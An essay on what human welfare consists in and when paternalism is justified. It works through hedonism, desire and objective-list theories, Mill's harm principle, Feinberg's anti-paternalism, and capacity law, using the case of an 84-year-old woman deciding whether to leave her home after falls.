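# Safety, autonomy and the disputed meaning of human welfare

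## What welfare, safety and autonomy mean, and why theories of welfare disagree

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a person in itself, as opposed to what is useful to them or morally good. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about what it consists of, and they now usually sort the answers into three families: pleasure and the absence of suffering; getting what one wants; and a list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The disagreement matters in practice whenever keeping someone physically safe means overriding their choice, because relatives, doctors and governments who all want what is good for that person may disagree about what that is.

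An ordinary example, which this report calls the care case, illustrates this. A woman of 84 lives alone and has fallen twice. She is of sound mind and wants to stay in her home, but her children and her doctor urge her to enter a care home. She can stay at home as before, stay with monitoring (such as a pendant alarm and sensors that alert someone when she falls), or move. Suppose nobody yet knows how likely a third fall is, how much the monitoring would help, how lonely she is now, or what daily life in the care home is like. Learning these facts will resolve only some of the disagreement about her.

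### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes welfare from other kinds of value by the notion of "good for". A painting by Vermeer may have a serene beauty, which is a kind of goodness, but its beauty is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but not necessarily good for the giver. Welfare can also be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony, and one can assess it at a moment or across a whole life. The two assessments may differ, since a bad month of settling in might be part of a good last decade.

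Safety here means a person's protection from death, injury and illness. Most theories treat safety as useful to welfare but not part of it, because staying alive and unhurt matters for what a person can then enjoy, do or have. Health is a partial exception, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that it might be a constituent of welfare, though not plausibly the only one. In the care case, if safety were good in itself, it would count in favour of the care home regardless of what her days there would be like. If safety is only useful, it counts only through the years it adds and the pain it prevents.

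Autonomy means running your own life by your own judgement. It requires both the capacity to decide and freedom from interference, and a person can lose one without the other. For example, the woman would lose her capacity if she developed dementia and her freedom if she were kept in a locked ward. Whether autonomy is itself part of welfare is a separate dispute.

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. Soft paternalists interfere only when the choice is not informed, voluntary and competent, while hard paternalists will interfere even when it is. Suppose the woman thinks a third fall could not do her much harm, and her doctor knows otherwise. A soft paternalist may interfere long enough to correct her mistake. If she then understands the risk and still refuses to move, only a hard paternalist can keep interfering. Urging her to move is not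 paternalism in this sense, since it leaves the choice with her. But if her son threatens to stop visiting unless she goes, her agreement may not be voluntary.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has questioned whether we need a notion of welfare. He argues that we can explain our choices by pointing to particular goods ("I listen to this music because I enjoy it") without mentioning well-being, and that no theory is ever likely to tell us how to compare such goods. But people do compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a highly paid job many miles from one's friends and family. The woman faces a similar choice between company and nursing or her own kitchen, and it is natural to ask which would be better for her on the whole.

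### Hedonism

Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. For Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who helped to found utilitarianism, the value of a pleasure depends chiefly on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Hedonists defend the theory mainly by asking how anything could benefit a person except insofar as they enjoy it. This challenge leads even critics to concede a good deal. Parfit (1984) wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that on all plausible theories hedonism is at least part of the truth.

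A hedonist would decide the care case by adding up the woman's expected enjoyment under each option and subtracting her expected suffering, though both are very uncertain. To use invented numbers, suppose she can expect four more years at home at 6 units of enjoyment a year, with a one-in-four chance of a fracture that would cause 12 units of pain and misery. The total for home is 24 minus 3, or 21. If she can expect five years in the care home at 4 units a year, the total there is 20, so home is slightly better. But if she would settle in well enough to enjoy 4.5 units a year, the care home's total rises to 22.5 and it becomes the better option. Monitoring might be better than both if the sensors reduced the harm from falls and she forgot they were there, or worse than both if she felt watched all day. The hedonist's verdict therefore depends on her moods, her pain and her life expectancy,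 and her preference for staying at home matters only as evidence about these.

Parfit held that, on every plausible theory of welfare, when we decide what is in someone's interests we should discount later years because they are uncertain, but never merely because they are later. So a good year at 89 counts as much as a good year now, provided she lives to have it.

Hedonists must first say what pleasure is. Quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy do not seem to share any distinctive feeling. Parfit suggested that they are alike in that people want them while having them. On the view he called preference-hedonism, the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. He borrows the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this view Freud chose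 the better state of mind, even if it is odd to call it the more pleasant one. Defining pleasure by preference, however, moves hedonism some way towards the desire theory.

A more serious complaint is that hedonists value all kinds of pleasure equally. In one thought experiment, a soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, whose faint pleasure lasts as long as one likes. If only duration and intensity count, a long enough oyster life must be better. Some hedonists accept this. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by adding quality to Bentham's two measures, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of animal pleasure. Critics have long replied that if a pleasure is better because it is nobler, then nobility has value beyond the pleasure itself, and Mill has abandoned hedonism.

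The most famous objection to hedonism is a thought experiment. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) asks us to imagine a machine that can give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, while it seemed to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would not know that you were in the tank, and others could plug in too, so you would not need to stay out to look after them. Nozick thought you would not plug in for life, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone long in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If he is right, hedonism leaves out something that matters to us besides how life feels from the inside.

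The next step in the argument is less clear. The chapter *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares Nozick's four-paragraph passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. A hedonist can accept that people would refuse the machine, which is a claim about what they want, and still deny that the machine would be worse for them, which is a claim about their welfare. Nozick's 1989 restatement comes closer to the claim about welfare. He describes a man whose life is full of satisfaction and who never finds out that the friends who praise his art snicker behind his back, his mate has secret affairs and his children detest him. Few of us would wish such a life on our own children.

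Suppose, similarly, that the woman in the care case agrees to stay at home only if nobody watches her, and her daughter hides the sensors and tells her there are none. If the sensors work and she never finds out, a hedonist must say that the lie has not made her worse off. Many people would say that it has wronged her, and a hedonist can agree. Theories of welfare disagree about whether it has also made her worse off.

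One reply is that people refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they already have. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the refusal, and supports this with an inverted scenario in which participants learn that their present lives are simulated and may choose to unplug. If people cared about reality, we would expect them to be keen to leave, but De Brigard reads their choices as a sign of cognitive bias. This weakens the inference from "I would not plug in" to "reality matters to me", but does not defeat it. A person who unplugs also loses the friends and projects they had inside, so a wish to stay may express love for particular people rather than inertia. More importantly, some versions of the thought experiment involve no switch. In one, a person lives a happy and accomplished life in the real world,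 while another, in a tank since birth, receives a recording of all the same experiences, with a small jolt of pleasure added at the end. Hedonism implies that the second has the better life. Status quo bias cannot explain why some people find that absurd.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a revisionist trend of doubt about Nozick's argument. It also describes an "expertise objection" to that trend, according to which we may learn little from lay people's responses because philosophers have practice in setting aside the irrelevant details of a thought experiment. The objection may be right, but it is not obvious that training in philosophy makes people less attached to their own lives.

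The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the hedonist's best reply is to admit that the objection is appealing and explain its appeal without accepting it. Pleasure is easiest to get when one is not aiming at it, so people who believe that friendship and achievement matter for their own sake pursue them wholeheartedly and end up happier. Hedonists would therefore expect us to find the experience machine repellent, whether or not we ought to. This is a respectable answer, but it proves less than it seems to, because rival theorists can explain the appeal of pleasure in the same way. They can say that we enjoy getting what we want, and so come to mistake the enjoyment for the point. The encyclopedia seems right both to call the result a stand-off and to warn against dismissing hedonism after a quick run-through of the machine.

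### Desire theories

According to desire theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants, or what one would want if better informed. The machine leaves my desire to write a great novel unsatisfied, because in the tank I do not write one. The hidden sensors make the woman's life worse in one respect, even if she never knows about them, because she wants not to be watched. The theory was also influenced by economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices. Desire theory also appeals to people who dislike the idea that experts know better, because it makes what is good for a person depend ultimately on that person.

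In the care case, a simple desire theory implies that staying is best for her, because she wants to stay. But desire theorists have had to qualify their view several times, and each qualification makes the answer depend on something more than her wanting to stay.

A desire theory of welfare has to restrict which desires count. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. If every fulfilled desire benefits the person who had it, this cure makes Parfit's own life go better, which is hard to believe. His remedy is the Success Theory, on which only desires about one's own life count. It is not easy to say which desires those are. On this theory, an exile who wants his children to do well, and cannot hear from them, is no worse off if an avalanche kills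 one of them. But if he tried to be a good father and his mistakes ruin their lives, his own life has gone worse, though he never knows it. The woman in the care case may want her daughter to stop worrying, which looks like a desire about her daughter. But if what she wants is to be a mother who is not a burden, the desire is about her own life, and it counts in favour of the alarm or the care home.

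Desire theorists must also decide how to add desires up. Parfit supposes that someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake each morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, and you will always have one to hand. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful, as long as you take it within the hour. If we sum the desires a person fulfils, weighted by strength, the injection improves your life enormously. Parfit concludes that we should look to global preferences, which are about one's life or some part of it considered as a whole, rather than add up local ones. This seems right for the care case too. The woman may most want to be somewhere with a nurse when she is lying on the bathroom floor at three in the morning, and most want to be left alone on an ordinary afternoon. On a global view, her welfare depends on how she wants her last years to go when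 she takes both kinds of moment into account.

People can also desire things out of ignorance. A young man who has lived in a monastery since childhood may choose to remain a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener outside, with no idea what those lives are like. Cases like this lead many desire theorists to say that the best life is the one a person would desire if fully informed. The woman is a little like the monk, since she has presumably never lived in a care home. She could learn a good deal from a trial stay of a few weeks, and on this version of the theory, that could change what is best for her.

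But two cautions apply before her children conclude that she would want to move if only she knew. First, her actual desires still matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a person would want something once informed but does not in fact want it, giving it to them fulfils no desire they have. Calling it a benefit anyway means abandoning desire theory for an objective list theory. Second, even if she came to be glad of the move, as people often say residents who resisted it are a year later, that would not show it was best for her unless we also had reason to think she would have been less glad had she stayed. Parfit gives the example of choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He stays in and never regrets it, but it may be equally true that he would never have regretted going to the party. If later contentment showed which choice was better,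 each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible.

The hardest case for an informed desire theory is one in which more information would not change what a person wants. John Rawls imagined someone who prefers, above everything else, to count the blades of grass on various lawns. Suppose this person has a brilliant mathematical mind, knows fully what they could achieve with it, and still prefers to count grass. On an informed desire theory, counting grass is the best life for them. Some desire theorists accept this, provided the person really is informed and is not suffering from some neurosis. Others reply that no actual person is like that. Parfit thought this second reply a poor defence, since anyone who agrees that the imaginary counter would be making a mistake has already given up the claim that informed preference is what makes things good. A more general worry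 behind the example goes back to Aristotle. We seem to want things because we think they are good, but desire theorists have to say that things are good for us because we want them.

### Objective lists and some mixed views

Objective list theorists side with Aristotle. They hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes rational activity, the development of one's abilities, knowledge, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. Among the bad things he lists are being deceived, being manipulated, and losing one's liberty or dignity. The strongest argument for such a view is that it gives the answers most people want in cases that are difficult for rival theories. On this view, the life in the tank lacks knowledge and achievement, and the grass-counter is wasting her gifts. Nozick ended up close to this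 position. In 1989 he wrote that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it.

The theory's implications for the woman depend on which items are on the list and how much each one weighs, and most lists don't give weights. Friendship may favour the care home if the residents talk to one another and few people visit her at home. Dignity may favour staying at home, but it may not if she can no longer wash herself there and someone in the care home would help her discreetly. The hidden sensors count against her welfare because they involve deception. A list theorist will want to know many things that a hedonist would treat only as clues to her mood, such as whether residents can lock their doors, whether she could bring her piano and whether she would still decide when to get up.

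The main objection is that such a theory alienates people from their own good. Suppose the woman has always preferred her own company, but her children tell her that the care home has a lively common room and that friendship is good for her. She goes, takes no pleasure in it and wants none of it, yet the simplest kind of list theory implies that she is better off in that respect, which is hard to accept. Many philosophers hold that something can make my life better only if I have a favourable attitude towards it, or would have one if I were rational and informed. This is called the resonance constraint. The related charge of elitism is that list theorists present the tastes of the educated as everyone's welfare.

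Objective list theorists have several answers. A theory could be elitist and still be true. The list may include enjoyment and living by one's own judgment, in which case forcing a solitary person into the common room damages her welfare in two ways. Some critics add that a list rests only on intuition, but defenders of hedonism and desire theory also have to appeal at some point to what seems right on reflection. The most promising answer to the charge of alienation, though, is to give up the pure theory for a hybrid, such as the one Parfit sketches at the end of his discussion. Hedonists argue that knowledge or beauty would be worth nothing to a person who took no pleasure in them and had no wish for them to continue, and infer that all the value lay in the pleasure. That follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps what is good for people is the combination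 of knowing, loving or making something worthwhile and being glad of it. On a hybrid view, the common room would do the solitary woman no good until she came to like it, but if she did, that would be better for her than equal pleasure from something worthless.

Hybrid theories avoid the worst results of the simpler theories, but they still have the problem of weights. A defender also has to say what happens when one half is present without the other, for example whether a true friendship that has stopped giving any pleasure is worth nothing or just less.

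On a life satisfaction theory, championed by the philosopher L. W. Sumner, a person's life goes well to the extent that they are satisfied with it as a whole. Much of the psychology of happiness relies on measures of life satisfaction, which are practical because researchers can simply ask people. In the care case, one would ask the woman how satisfied she is with her life, both now and after a trial stay. But people can learn to be satisfied with very little, and their satisfaction may rest on a false belief, as it does for the man whose friends snicker behind his back. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka explain what belongs on the list by arguing that things are good for us because they perfect human nature, as exercising reason does. A perfectionist would ask which of the three options keeps the woman thinking, planning and doing things for herself, and might well prefer a demanding life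 at home to a comfortable one in care. The standard objection is that perfecting your human nature is not the same as having a life that is good for you.

### What philosophers think

In 2020, 1,785 philosophers, about 23% of those invited, completed a survey run by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 967 answered the question about well-being. About 53% accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% hedonism or a similar experience-based view, while about 25% fell under "other". These figures overlap because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Counting only those who endorsed a single theory, the shares are 50%, 15% and 10%. Of the 1,642 who answered the question about the experience machine, 77% would not enter, 13% would, and 10% gave some other answer.

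Refusing to enter the machine does not imply support for the objective list theory. Desire theorists also have good reason to refuse, which may be part of why refusal is so much more popular than any one theory. PhilPapers asked whether respondents would enter, and someone could think that the machine offers the best life for them but decline it for other reasons.

A poll like this is good evidence about the state of a debate, but much weaker evidence about which theory is true. It shows no consensus among people who have mostly heard the standard arguments, and only a clear minority favour hedonism. Expert opinion is a good guide in fields with some record of converging on the truth, and it is doubtful whether philosophy has one. The sample is also weighted heavily towards English-speaking universities and the analytic tradition, and those who answered may differ from the three-quarters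 who did not. The poll also doesn't measure how 84-year-olds would like others to treat them. A relative who used it to choose an objective list for the woman in the care case would be relying on a bare majority, and would still have to decide what goes on the list.

### Which disagreement is it?

People who disagree about a case like hers often disagree about several things at once. Her son might say that she would be miserable in the care home, which is a claim about what the move would cause. That claim can matter to hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists alike, and it can be tested against evidence such as a trial stay, her own reports and how other residents have fared. Two committed hedonists could disagree about it until they saw such evidence.

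Suppose he says instead that life in there, however cheerful, would be no life for her. Now he is making a claim about what welfare is. No record of her moods will refute him, because he has already granted that she might be cheerful. What bears on this claim is argument of the kind that the tank and the grass-counter provoke, and the argument has not ended. (Some measures of welfare try to avoid choosing between the theories, and work with what they share.)

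Or he may say that it is her house and her decision. He could still agree with his sister that their mother would be better off in care, whichever theory of welfare they use. His claim is then about how much her welfare matters compared with other things, such as her right to run her own life. Parfit draws this distinction when he considers whether it is wrong to force someone to do what will be best for him. He says we may well think it wrong because it infringes the person's autonomy, but this has no bearing on what would be best for him. Other people's interests, such as the daughter's lost sleep and the cost of the care home, may also be good reasons for one choice or another, but they are not facts about the mother's welfare.

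Asking each person what discovery would change their mind can show what kind of disagreement they have. If the daughter would drop her case on learning that the alarm prevents most serious injuries, she and her brother were disagreeing about causes. If no finding about falls, moods or loneliness would change either person's mind, they disagree about what welfare is or how much it should count.

A theory of welfare therefore does not, by itself, determine when to interfere. Someone can hold a demanding view of the good life, on which most people choose badly, and still strictly oppose paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on some readings, Mill's position was close to this. Conversely, a desire theorist who thinks the best thing for the woman is whatever she would want if she were fully informed may be willing to overrule what she wants now.

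## The view that a person's own choice should decide

While theories of welfare remain unsettled, the simplest policy is to let the person concerned decide. Its best-known defence is Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill was a utilitarian, so he gave up any appeal to "abstract right" and tried to show that leaving adults to run their own lives does them good in the long run, counting the growth of their abilities as well as their comfort. Some later liberals, especially the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, argue instead that a competent adult has the right to decide, whether or not deciding does them good. Both arguments support letting the woman in the care case stay at home, but they can give different answers in other cases, and different objections weaken them.

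### Mill's argument

Mill's principle, now usually called the harm principle, is that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral", is never a sufficient reason. Mill called this one very simple principle, but Gerald Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that it is at least two. Hardly anyone disputes the first, that preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion, but many people dispute the second, that the person's own good never does.

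Mill wanted people to reason with one another, persuade, entreat, and even press advice on those who had not asked for it. He also thought we may avoid someone whose conduct we dislike, as long as we are not doing it to punish them. So he would not object if the woman's son visited less because he couldn't bear to find her on the floor. But threatening to stay away unless she moved would be using a penalty to control her, and Mill objected to that kind of pressure as much as to legal force.

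Mill's main reason for leaving her to decide is that she cares most about her own welfare and knows most about her own feelings and circumstances. Other people have to reason from generalisations, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit her. Her doctor may know how often people who have fallen twice fall again, but she knows which stairs she avoids after dark and how much she would mind someone else deciding when she gets up. Mill adds that a majority can judge fairly well how other people's conduct affects it, but that its opinion on a matter concerning only one person is at best a guess about that person's good, and often just distaste.

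This argument does not require her to be a good judge, only a better one than whoever would decide for her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound decision needs a correct forecast of what will happen under each option and a correct estimate of how much each outcome would matter to her. Her doctor gets the forecast right 80% of the time and the estimate 50%. She gets the forecast right 60% of the time and the estimate 85%. If these errors are independent, he gets both right 40% of the time and she does 51%. If he tells her what he knows about falls and she believes him, her figure rises to 68%. So it makes sense for Mill to favour advice and oppose compulsion. The doctor can explain his statistics in ten minutes, but she cannot so easily explain what her kitchen means to her. The doctor could also turn out to be the better judge, since she has never lived in a care home and 85% may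 greatly overstate how well she can foresee her feelings there. Mill asserted that people judge such things better than outsiders do, and psychologists have since tested how well people choose.

Mill also valued choosing for what it does to the chooser. He thought that judgement and self-control improve only with use, and that someone who lets others plan his life needs no faculty except imitation. He also thought people differ too much for one pattern of life to suit them all. A man can't get boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a warehouse to choose from, and Mill thought a suitable life was harder to find than suitable boots. Since nobody knows the whole truth about how to live, he argued, society should also permit "experiments of living" and learn from the results. The argument about developing abilities may count for less at 84 than at 20. But cooking her own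 meals probably helps the woman keep some of her abilities, and her neighbours could learn from how she gets on with a pendant alarm.

Mill's example of the unsafe bridge sets a limit to all this. An official sees a man about to step onto a bridge he knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. The official may seize him and turn him back, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But when harm is possible rather than certain, Mill says that only the person can judge whether his reason for taking the risk is good enough. Others should then warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. The woman may fall a third time, but this is not certain, and she has had plenty of warnings.

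One objection is that nobody's life concerns only themselves. If a mother breaks a hip, her daughter may lose sleep and weeks of work. Mill admits that people who harm themselves can seriously affect their relatives, and he lets society step in when someone breaks a definite duty, like a policeman who is drunk at work. Otherwise, he thinks a man whose bad habits grieve his family deserves only reproach for unkindness. On this view, the daughter may tell her mother how the worry affects her and decide how often to visit, but she may not have her mother moved out of her home.

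### Choice as evidence and choice as a right

Mill treats a choice largely as evidence. A person's voluntary choice suggests that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable, and letting him pursue his good in his own way is on the whole the best way to serve it. This argument fails wherever somebody else reliably knows better, so it can be strong for one kind of decision and weak for another. The rights argument does not depend on who knows better. If the woman has a right to decide where she lives, showing that she has misjudged her own good is irrelevant, just as it would be if she had misjudged which charity to leave the house to. The rights argument fails if there is no such right, if other considerations can outweigh it, or if the choice was not really hers.

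The evidence argument is stronger because there is no agreed definition of welfare. Anyone who overrules the widow must predict what will happen to her and also decide what would count as good for her, using a theory that many philosophers reject, whichever one they choose. She has relevant evidence whichever theory is true, because she knows a good deal about her moods, her wants, and the friendships and occupations she would lose by moving. Mill's experiments of living are also relevant, because a government that imposes a single false theory of welfare on every frail widow makes the same mistake about all of them at once.

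Disagreement about welfare gives only limited support to the view that a person's own choice should decide. Knowing your own feelings does not qualify you to say whether hedonism is true, and if nobody knows what welfare is, the person choosing doesn't either. The disagreement does make everyone less able to say with confidence that her choice is a mistake, which is enough for Mill if interference itself does harm. It helps much less where the theories agree, and hardly any of them implies that lying on a bathroom floor for six hours with a broken hip is good for her.

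The rights argument doesn't depend on the disagreement about welfare. Suppose philosophers proved hedonism, somebody built a reliable meter for pleasure and suffering, and it showed that she would have a better balance of the two in the care home. The evidence argument would then give her children a reason to move her, but a defender of her right to decide would still leave the choice to her. That defender does need to explain when a choice is really hers.

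### Feinberg's sovereignty and the tests of a voluntary choice

*Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986), the third of four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law, compares a competent adult to a sovereign state. Feinberg calls sovereignty "an all or nothing concept", so even a small, well-meant invasion violates it. As Malm explains in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), it makes no difference on this view whether the harm the state wants to prevent is large or the coercion it would need is small.

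Feinberg holds that a person is sovereign only over voluntary choices. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thinks the risk of harm to oneself is never a good reason for the criminal law to prohibit substantially voluntary conduct, but is always a good, though not necessarily sufficient, reason to prohibit conduct that falls short of that standard. Feinberg is therefore a soft paternalist who rejects hard paternalism, and his position depends almost entirely on how he tests for voluntariness.

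A choice is not fully voluntary if the person lacks the capacity to make it, if someone has forced, threatened or manipulated them into it, if they are ignorant or mistaken about what they are choosing, or if panic, drink or exhaustion is temporarily distorting their judgement. No choice is completely voluntary, so Feinberg asks whether it is voluntary enough, and he sets a higher standard when the harm might be greater or harder to reverse. The choice does not have to be wise. The woman's choice meets the standard if she understands her chances of falling and still prefers to stay. It might not if a grandson who lives with her rent-free has persuaded her that care homes drug their residents.

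Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, interprets Feinberg as holding that a person's own good gives no reason at all to restrict their liberty, not even a reason that liberty outweighs. Grill finds this unreasonable on several grounds, none of which assumes that people mistake their own good. One is that we would sometimes have to let people do themselves severe harm that they did not intend.

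He seems right about extreme cases. If holding a man back for two minutes would save his legs, it is hard to believe that his interest in keeping them is no reason to do it. Feinberg's defenders can reply that a rule with an exception for large benefits will soon have exceptions for everything, because people who interfere usually think the benefit is large. This is a good reply, but it is about what happens when fallible people apply a rule, so it is closer to Mill's argument than to a claim that sovereignty is absolute.

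### Paternalism as an insult

Other philosophers object to how the paternalist regards the other person. Jonathan Quong, whom the philosopher Turner discusses, holds that paternalism is presumptively wrong because it denies someone's status as a free and equal citizen. In his view, the paternalist typically acts because they judge the other person unable to advance their own interests. Seana Shiffrin objects that paternalists substitute their own judgement for that of the person they are trying to help. *Identity Threat* illustrates her point with an example in which Tina steers Ursula's choice of where to study because Tina thinks she is better at making it. Ursula may agree that Tina knows more about education and still resent what she did, because knowing more does not entitle Tina to decide.

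This account explains why people often mind being managed even when it turns out well, which the evidence argument cannot. The woman in the care case might be furious to discover hidden sensors even if they had just called an ambulance for her. But Fox (2019) criticises the idea that acting on a low opinion of someone's judgement is a special kind of insult. Turner denies that paternalism is inherently disrespectful, and thinks it fits the distant relationship between state and citizen better than it fits friendship. Turner's view has some merit, because a law requiring smoke alarms in every house implies no judgement of this woman in particular, whereas locking her front door does. And if paternalism is only presumptively wrong, as Quong says, a large enough benefit might justify the insult.

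### The view in law and care

Parliament wrote much of this view into the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales. Under its opening principles, others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to do so. They may not treat her as unable to decide "merely because" her decision is unwise. Others may decide for her only if she lacks capacity, and they must then act in her best interests.

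A person lacks capacity under the Act if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at a time, so the woman might be unable to manage her investments but still able to decide where to live. The word "merely" leaves some room for judgement, because an unwise decision can be a reason to check a person's capacity even though it cannot prove that she lacks it.

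People who work in disability services call a related idea the "dignity of risk". The phrase comes from Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the ordinary professional term of its day. Perske ran an association in Omaha for children with intellectual disabilities and had toured services in Denmark and Sweden. In Stockholm, members of youth clubs had to learn to find their own way to a clubroom in the city centre. In Örebro, he saw a 19-year-old with Down's syndrome operating a punch press that could have crushed his hand. Perske wrote of "a dehumanizing indignity in safety" and thought American institutions were damaging their residents' dignity and development by removing nearly every risk.

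Perske's article gives only partial support to the view that a person's choice should decide. He asked for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, matched to a person's abilities, not for whatever risk the person preferred. Staff also made some of the choices. On some outings, the leaders arranged to be "called away" so that members had to entertain themselves, which is closer to paternalism meant to foster growth than to deference. Perske reported what he saw on a tour and gave no accident figures, so his account is weak evidence of how safe these arrangements were. In the more recent *Dignity of Risk*, Meadours and Gaventa, a self-advocate and a trainer, speak more plainly of a right to be in situations that carry risk and to learn from mistakes.

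Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, takes this to rule out much existing law. According to its *General comment No. 1* (2014), states may not remove someone's power to decide because of a diagnosis, because her decision seems likely to turn out badly, or because she fails a test of whether she can understand and weigh information. The Mental Capacity Act uses such a test. The Committee wants states to support people in deciding for themselves. If real efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her "will and preferences", not on her best interests. Safeguards against pressure must respect her right "to take risks and make mistakes".

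A United Nations (2018) correction made the Committee's position stricter by changing an "and" to an "or" in its definition of substitute decision-making. An arrangement now meets the definition if it has any one of three features, such as basing decisions on what others believe to be the person's objective best interests. Governments have interpreted Article 12 in very different ways, and many countries still have guardianship. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes a 2025 recommendation that North Korea abolish it.

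### Preferences, addiction and slavery

Some choices seem to deserve less deference because of how the person came to make them. People form adaptive preferences when they scale down their wants to what seems available, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Mill described something similar in people who conform so thoroughly that they can no longer form strong wishes of their own. The woman might insist on staying at home because the only care home she has seen was grim. Or she might move, find that nobody has time to take her out, and after a year stop wanting to go out.

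An adapted preference is poor evidence of what is good for someone because it partly reflects how few options she had, and this is a problem for the evidence argument. But circumstances shape every preference, and a woman of 84 who no longer wants to climb mountains has not necessarily suffered an injustice. Improving the options and seeing whether the preference changes is usually better than overriding it. For example, she could be shown a good care home and offered a few weeks there. Mill's remedy for people who had lost the habit of choosing was more freedom, since the habit comes only with practice. However, someone whose upbringing taught her to expect very little may refuse the better option too, and people who would defer to her choice have to accept this drawback of their view.

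Addiction raises the question of which choice should count. A man may resolve at breakfast to stop drinking and be in a bar by noon. His settled resolution is usually better evidence of what is good for him than his craving is, and a severe craving may make the noon drink less than voluntary. But if every addicted choice is involuntary, soft paternalists may interfere with anyone who smokes. Mill was wary of such interference. He supported special restrictions on a drinker convicted of violence while drunk, to protect other people, but he thought that taxing drink solely to make it harder to obtain differed from prohibition only in degree. He also called the sellers' interest in promoting excess "a real evil" that justified restrictions on them. People who want the person's own choice to decide can also let the man bind himself, for instance by asking a bar to refuse him. The bar then enforces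 the choice he made earlier, with a clearer head, over his later one.

Mill allowed an exception for choices that would destroy the power to choose. He thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. The evidence argument explains why. One reason to trust someone's choice is that he can stop if it goes badly, so his carrying on is some evidence that it suits him. A slave cannot stop, so his remaining a slave is not evidence of this kind. Mill adds that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". The rights argument has more difficulty with the exception, because full sovereignty over oneself would seem to include the right to give it away. Its defenders can accept that right and still say that courts should refuse to enforce such a contract, because a court could rarely be sure that anyone had made it voluntarily.

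The exception does not clearly help the woman's doctor, even though a fatal fall would also end all her choices. The slave agrees to give up his freedom, while she is choosing a life in which she goes on making decisions and runs some risk of dying. Moving may be harder to reverse than staying, especially if her family sells the house.

### Who decides that she is competent?

Both arguments need someone to judge whether a person is fit to choose, and the assessor's own view of welfare can influence that judgment unnoticed. A patient who refuses her doctor's advice may be assessed several times, when she might never have been assessed if she had agreed. The test of whether she can "use or weigh" information is a particular problem, because an assessor who thinks safety matters most may conclude that a patient who gives it little weight has failed to weigh it. Assessors who follow Feinberg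 in requiring riskier choices to be more voluntary must also first decide which outcomes are bad for the patient, and how bad. Pope argues that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

Mill saw the danger of wrongly judging people unfit to decide for themselves. He noted that people who do "what nobody does" risked a legal inquiry into their sanity, after which their property might go to their relatives. Yet he made a larger mistake of the same kind when he excluded whole societies from his principle as "barbarians", whom a despot might govern for their own improvement. His principle offers no other protection to people once they are classed as immature.

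One response is to stop making protection depend on competence. *The Duty Against Paternalism* argues that liberals should protect freedom, which children and animals can have, as well as autonomy, so even a defective choice deserves protection. The UN Committee moves in a similar direction by rejecting capacity tests. This goes too far in some cases. If an infection leaves an older woman delirious for a few days and she tries to walk out into the snow in her nightdress, someone should stop her, even if she is clear that she wants to go. The Committee's alternative also still requires an assessor, because someone has to interpret a person's will when she can't express it.

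It seems better to keep the tests and make them harder to abuse. Assessors can ask how she reached her decision rather than whether they would make the same one. They can also ask whether they would accept the same reasoning if it had led her to agree with them. If she could choose the care home after a five-minute conversation, it is suspicious to require three interviews before she can refuse it. These checks would catch some of the worst cases, though they would not make the assessment neutral.

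### The verdict on the care case

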